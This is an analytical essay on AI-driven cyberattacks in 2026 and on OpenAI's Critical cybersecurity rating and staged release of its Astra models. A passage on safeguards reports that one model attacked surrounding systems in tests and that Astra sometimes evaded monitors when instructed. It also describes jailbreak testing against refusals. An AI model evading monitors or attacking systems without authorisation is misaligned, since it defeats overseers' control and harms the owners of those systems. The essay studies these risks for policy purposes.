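In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day campaign by a team of AI agents against an Asian government it did not name. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents took control of 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Lagonsin writes that the operation then moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking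 campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities.

Dream says it recovered the agents' complete workspace and used it to reconstruct the campaign. That should be much better evidence than a guess from coding style, but Dream declined to share the data with Reuters.

A day after Dream's post, Taiwan's government confirmed that attackers had used AI agents against its agencies in July. It said the attack combined manual work with AI assistance and that the agencies had dealt with it. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the target and set the objective. The two accounts are compatible if "autonomous" describes only how the agents carried out their orders, not the whole operation.

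### How firm the attributions are

| Case | Who was responsible | Public evidence of their identity |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic ("high confidence") | None |
| Mexican government bodies | A group that Trend Micro tracks under its own label | Technical traces that link separate reports to the same group |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | Unnamed criminals, according to Google | None |
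| Taiwan, July 2026 | Attackers abroad, according to the government; probably linked to China, according to Dream's researchers | Language of the attackers' messages |

It is fairly certain that Taiwan was the target Dream described. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that an unnamed source identified Taiwan to the *Financial Times* and that the stolen data was in traditional Chinese characters. The evidence linking the attack to China is weaker. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* notes that Dream did not blame a specific group and that its researchers relied on messages in simplified Chinese. People in Singapore and Malaysia also use simplified characters, and an attacker can plant messages in any language. Taiwan's statement did not mention China.

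The attackers' skill matters more than their nationality for judging AI models. These four cases are evidence that AI speeds up capable attackers. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, though it would have needed more time and staff. RAND found that agents can enable novices to carry out simple attacks, but none of the four cases is publicly known to be a novice's work.

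### Old flaws still work

Most attackers don't need a zero-day. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals still succeed with flaws that have been public for years and rarely do extra work unless forced to. As of September, he had seen no increase in zero-day use. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise found that the known AI campaigns relied on missing updates, default passwords and exposed services. In November, the NCSC said that the weaknesses behind the "marked rise" it reported in AI-assisted attacks were not new either.

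The late 2026 figures mostly support this. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). The monthly average rose by about 67%. Google attributes the rise to attackers exploiting serious flaws faster, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

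Cisco Talos, another security group, found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Exploited flaws therefore fell by about a third as a share of published ones (1.37/2.05 = 0.67). Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June and published 1,415 in October. When Talos counted those flaws on the day of release, attackers had already exploited one. Defenders are evidently using AI to find flaws far faster than attackers are exploiting new ones.

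The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is consistent with Sanabria, because attackers may start using a flaw within days and still be using it years later. Tests that supply a known flaw, as ExploitBench does, are therefore probably the most relevant for predicting current attacks. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier or more efficient to use AI on published flaws and fixes than to search for zero-days.

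### A judgement that dated quickly

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks published in February 2026, describes autonomous attacks as limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the failures behind this judgement included running irrelevant commands, losing track of an attack's state, and needing a person's help to recover from simple errors.

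This was a fair reading of the tests at the time, but later results made it outdated. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy on every run in November. Open-weight models were also catching up. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

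The judgement has proved more accurate as a description of real attacks. Of the four cases, only Dream's comes close to a long attack run by agents alone, and Taiwan's government describes a mixture of people and AI.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Rapid7 found AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. The true share is probably higher. A victim can usually see what an attacker did on the network, but not whether a person or a model chose each step. If investigators recognise AI in a fraction u of the incidents that involve it, and never see it where it isn't, the true share is

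0.08 / u

This gives 16% if they recognise half of the cases and 32% if they recognise a quarter.

All four cases came to light because someone outside the attack could examine the AI's work. Anthropic had the attackers' requests, Dream recovered the agents' files, Trend Micro used leaked conversations, and Google had the exploit's code. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and tidies up its code may leave none of this evidence. Withdrawing a tool also doesn't remove existing copies. The FBI says that copies and a paid edition of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, are still in use after its author took it down on 8 October, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

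Incident totals can also fall while attacks become more serious. The Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *資通安全網路月報* (2026), a monthly security report, covers the July attacks by AI agents, which led to a data leak from a cloud service. Government bodies reported 145 incidents that month, 38% fewer than a year earlier, and 62 of the 145 were exercises. A campaign that takes over dozens of accounts may add only a few reports to the total.

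Public records can also overcount attacks. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that has two entries for Google's zero-day case. One, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), refers only to hackers. The other, *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), attributes the attack to groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia, although Google had said the attackers were criminals. AI generated both summaries. Anyone who counted the entries would find two attacks instead of one, and might attribute the second to three governments.

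Reports of attacks also arrive late. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the espionage campaign. Attackers may have to wait for a capable model that they can use freely, since developers restrict access to the strongest ones. Open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated four to six months. If investigation and publication take another one or two months, an ability that evaluators first measured in April might not appear in public reports of attacks until sometime between September and December.

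### What few attacks say about a high score

Even a complete count of real attacks would not be a good check on test scores, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Criminals could keep using old flaws even if a model were very good at finding zero-days. Sanabria also points out that benchmark results often leave out the cost, and a five-figure bill might put attackers off. Cost is less of an obstacle than it seemed, at least on undefended networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Safeguards, the risk of detection and the work of turning access into money still give attackers reasons to hold back.

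Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the lack of zero-day attacks should count against the tests. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that models can or cannot produce useful zero-days for attackers. If they can, there is an 80% chance of seeing few such attacks anyway, because old flaws are enough. If they can't, the chance is 95%. After seeing few attacks, the probability that models have the ability is

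0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46

so it has barely moved from 50%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever attackers have easier options. If organisations started installing updates within hours, those options would shrink and the 80% would fall. At 20%, the same lack of attacks would reduce the probability to about 17%, and would be a good reason to doubt the test results.

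## OpenAI's Critical rating and decisions about release

Developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether to release a model, because they can't wait for real attacks to reveal how dangerous it is. The largest developers set *capability thresholds* in advance, which are levels of ability at which they promise stricter protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

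### What High and Critical mean

In the framework's April 2025 version, a model rated High removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says a model can qualify as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* also mentions help with complex intrusions.

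A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, in many hardened and critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Much of the difference between the levels therefore depends on the words "many", "hardened" and "novel", which the framework doesn't quantify. OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for some of its biological tests, but its account of the cyber tests includes none. The rating is a judgement by OpenAI's staff, and two careful people could read the same results differently.

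Ordinary benchmarks can no longer determine whether a model has reached Critical capability. OpenAI's models' scores on CTFs rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and by September 2026 the company had retired its CTFs for assessing High capability because they were saturated.

### The first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In March, it extended the safeguards for that level to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), and in July it rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

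On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, calls Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

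It makes sense to act before the evidence is conclusive if missing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm. If a missed Critical model costs M and a needless delay costs F, the stricter protections are worthwhile once the probability p that the model is Critical exceeds

p = F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, a 10% chance that a model is dangerous is enough to justify flagging it. Nobody knows the real ratio, but if it is at least that large, "cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger.

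### How well the evidence fits

The table sets the parts of the Critical definition against the evidence OpenAI had in September.

| Part of the definition | Evidence that could meet it | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Unknown flaws in current software, turned into exploits that work | Exploits for a browser and an operating system; two more zero-days found during a benchmark |
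| Many hardened critical systems | Success against many different products with their normal protections on | One browser and one operating system in OpenAI's tests; browsers, phones and cloud databases in an outside company's |
| No human intervention | Runs in which people supply only the goal | Experts supervised for safety and checked the results |
| New strategies for complete attacks | A realistic network, a broad goal and no planted route | Nine of ten long attack scenarios solved at least once |

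Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the most prominent benchmark result but the weakest evidence. The test gives the model the flaw, so it can't show whether the model can find zero-days. OpenAI also suspects that remembering published flaws raised Astra's score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

OpenAI's experts ran the most relevant tests. They gave Astra the source code of widely used software, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, but the experts were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. Their request was a small human intervention, but it probably doesn't explain the result. Astra's attack on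 the operating system also took no more than 12 hours.

Two products hardly count as "many", so the rating also depends on the outside evidence. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability because a true success rate of up to 41% could still produce them. Irregular also ran its tests without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts had allowed it.

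OpenAI's plain-language summary is looser than the definition. It describes a model that can find and exploit flaws in many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Someone could accept that Astra fits this summary and still doubt that it met the formal condition. The case for the rating has become stronger since September because GPT-6 Astra has solved AISI's Zero Energy. That result bears directly on the condition about new strategies, although nobody was defending the network.

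### From the rating to a release

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Nine months later, OpenAI released a model rated Critical. OpenAI reasons that the rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, while the release decision depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

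OpenAI considered two routes to severe harm. Someone could use Astra to attack a hardened system, or Astra could attack one without authorisation. Because the second route could occur before release, the rating also affected development. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored how the model used tools inside the company and paused work that did not comply. It held back a large training run until 28 August.

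OpenAI added several layers of protection against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. A separate model can block the answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account. The other layers matter because refusals alone are weak against a persistent attacker. Even if Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, ten independent attempts would all fail only 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can reuse the prompts that work.

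Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would get past the complete system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. Its testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't, so a similar search should be harder for outsiders.

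The evidence on whether Astra takes unauthorised actions is mixed. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. The monitors run while Astra works, and OpenAI accepts that a harmful action could happen before they stop it. The safety case therefore depends more on Astra's good behaviour than one would expect from the number of safeguards.

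OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group relied on a longer safeguards report than the one OpenAI published, because some details could help attackers. This makes the release decision harder for outsiders to check than the rating. It is also harder to check because there is no agreed test for whether safeguards are "sufficient", whereas an outside evaluator can rerun a capability test.

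A threshold also means that a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in safeguards. An attacker may therefore prefer a model just below Critical to a slightly stronger one that is better protected. OpenAI gave the cheaper GPT-6 Sol a High rating on 22 September and applied the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of cyber requests, so about 20% succeeded, compared with 8.5% for Astra.

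### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel is the best-known evidence of the model's ability. The Hacker News reports that it also helped find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and a critical one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. These results support the word "many" better than September's evidence did, although "helped" is too vague to show how much people contributed to the Firefox work.

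In OpenAI's tests without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the task in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI recorded no violations when it added the instructions. The company also refined its safeguards against work that could damage industrial equipment or interrupt services that people's lives depend on.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two weeks, and OpenAI rated it Critical too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a set of evaluations for the Critical level. AISI had finished its own test four days earlier but did not publish the supporting results until December, two weeks after the model's release. Those results were the strongest outside evidence available to the public.

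### Who gets the permissive versions

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving defenders fuller access to its cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model for checking exploits and more advanced research.

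OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber features in stages, starting with a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Organisations can now apply for Blue on behalf of their teams. Individuals can apply after proving their identity, and must also turn on stronger account security. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

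The Critical rating is the same for every user, but how much of Astra's capability someone can use depends largely on a decision about their identity. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks that involve building an exploit to prove a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Blue. On simulated attacks for testing an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

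A model with a lower rating can be harder to get access to. OpenAI released Astra to the public with strong safeguards, but limited the less capable GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated only High, to vetted users because it refuses fewer requests.

### Other developers and the EU

Other developers treat cyber risk differently. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 had no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, had a cyber level based on uplift, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Both companies revise their policies often.

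The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU's AI law. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and this includes both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do. The code calls for rigorous evaluations that draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could, which makes small token budgets and poor scaffolds hard to defend. It also calls for independent evaluators in most cases. But developers define how much risk is acceptable, so the code doesn't set a common threshold.

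Because of these differences, the same test result could lead to different decisions. For example, AI agents solved all of RAND's challenges cheaply, from prompts that needed no expertise. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's Critical level, because the targets weren't hardened and the attacks weren't new. It matters more under a definition based on uplift, because it suggests that novices could do what they previously couldn't. By contrast, finding one sophisticated zero-day after weeks of expensive work would count towards OpenAI's definition, but it might add little expected harm if only a few rich governments could afford to repeat it.

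Developers can also restrict a model without a formal threshold requiring it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it through Project Glasswing, while OpenAI released Astra to everyone with its strongest abilities blocked. Both approaches aim to give defenders fuller access than attackers. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users the rest of the model, but it relies much more on safeguards that millions of people can probe for weaknesses.

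### Arguments over restricted access

The main argument for restricting release is that defenders need time. A model can find flaws and write exploits faster than maintainers can install fixes, so giving it to everyone at once would favour whoever acts first. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this and calls restriction a practical response. He says Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks already use GPT-6 Cyber for defence. Each can fix software that many other organisations use, so giving access to a few well-chosen customers can protect far more people.

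O'Shei objects that large companies can afford contracts and compliance checks, but most of the open-source projects they depend on can't. Independent maintainers may then receive large numbers of reports from other people's models without having the same tools to assess them. Individual applications to Blue and programmes that help open-source projects directly partly address this, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender, and applicants still have to wait for approval.

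Opus 4.6 found Firefox flaws that it could rarely exploit but Mythos Preview often could, which is evidence against O'Shei's other claim, that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it. If the skills can be separated, a developer could offer discovery and patching widely and restrict exploit development. But defenders also need exploits, to prove that a flaw deserves urgent attention.

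Tight safeguards can hinder people outside the programme. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. Approval can also reduce users' privacy. The Hacker News reports that, from 29 November, OpenAI planned to train on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts even if users had turned off the general training setting. Researchers would have reason to object if their sessions contained details of unfixed flaws.

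Vetting has limits. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted account, and every new customer adds accounts to protect. A very small programme is easier to secure but helps fewer defenders. Restricting access also does little to stop attacks on old, unpatched flaws, which most attackers still use. It does more to slow attackers who want to turn newly published flaws into exploits, the task on which the strongest models have improved most.

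### How long the head start lasts

Restricting one developer's model works only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months on cyber tasks, while Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap was six to seven months.

The choice of tasks could account for much of this difference. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short exercises, which put it four months behind. On The Last Ones it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which put it seven months behind. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, another area where the best closed models have been far ahead, so a longer estimate is unsurprising.

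The estimated lag between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on how success is measured. If Kimi K3's one complete attack in July was on The Last Ones, as its 32 steps suggest, it came three months after Mythos Preview's first. But Kimi K3's average progress was close to that of Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of about five months. Evaluators must also decide whether a restricted model counts as the frontier. Excluding Mythos Preview because the public couldn't use it would make open-weight models look closer, but it would hide the lead that the restriction was meant to protect.

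A steady lag in months doesn't mean a steady gap in ability. If a model's time horizon doubles every D months, a lag of L months leaves the frontier ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

For a five-month lag, this factor is about 1.5 if horizons double every 8 months and 2.1 if they double every 4.7 months. Faster progress therefore makes each month of restriction worth more, but attackers still get today's ability after the same number of months.

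For defenders, that number matters more than the size of the gap. If an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber arrives four to seven months after its launch, it will appear between March and June 2027. To clear the 887 kernel flaws still open in early November before then, maintainers would need to fix about 51 a week if the model arrives after four months, or about 29 a week if it arrives after seven. They would also need to get the updates onto people's machines.
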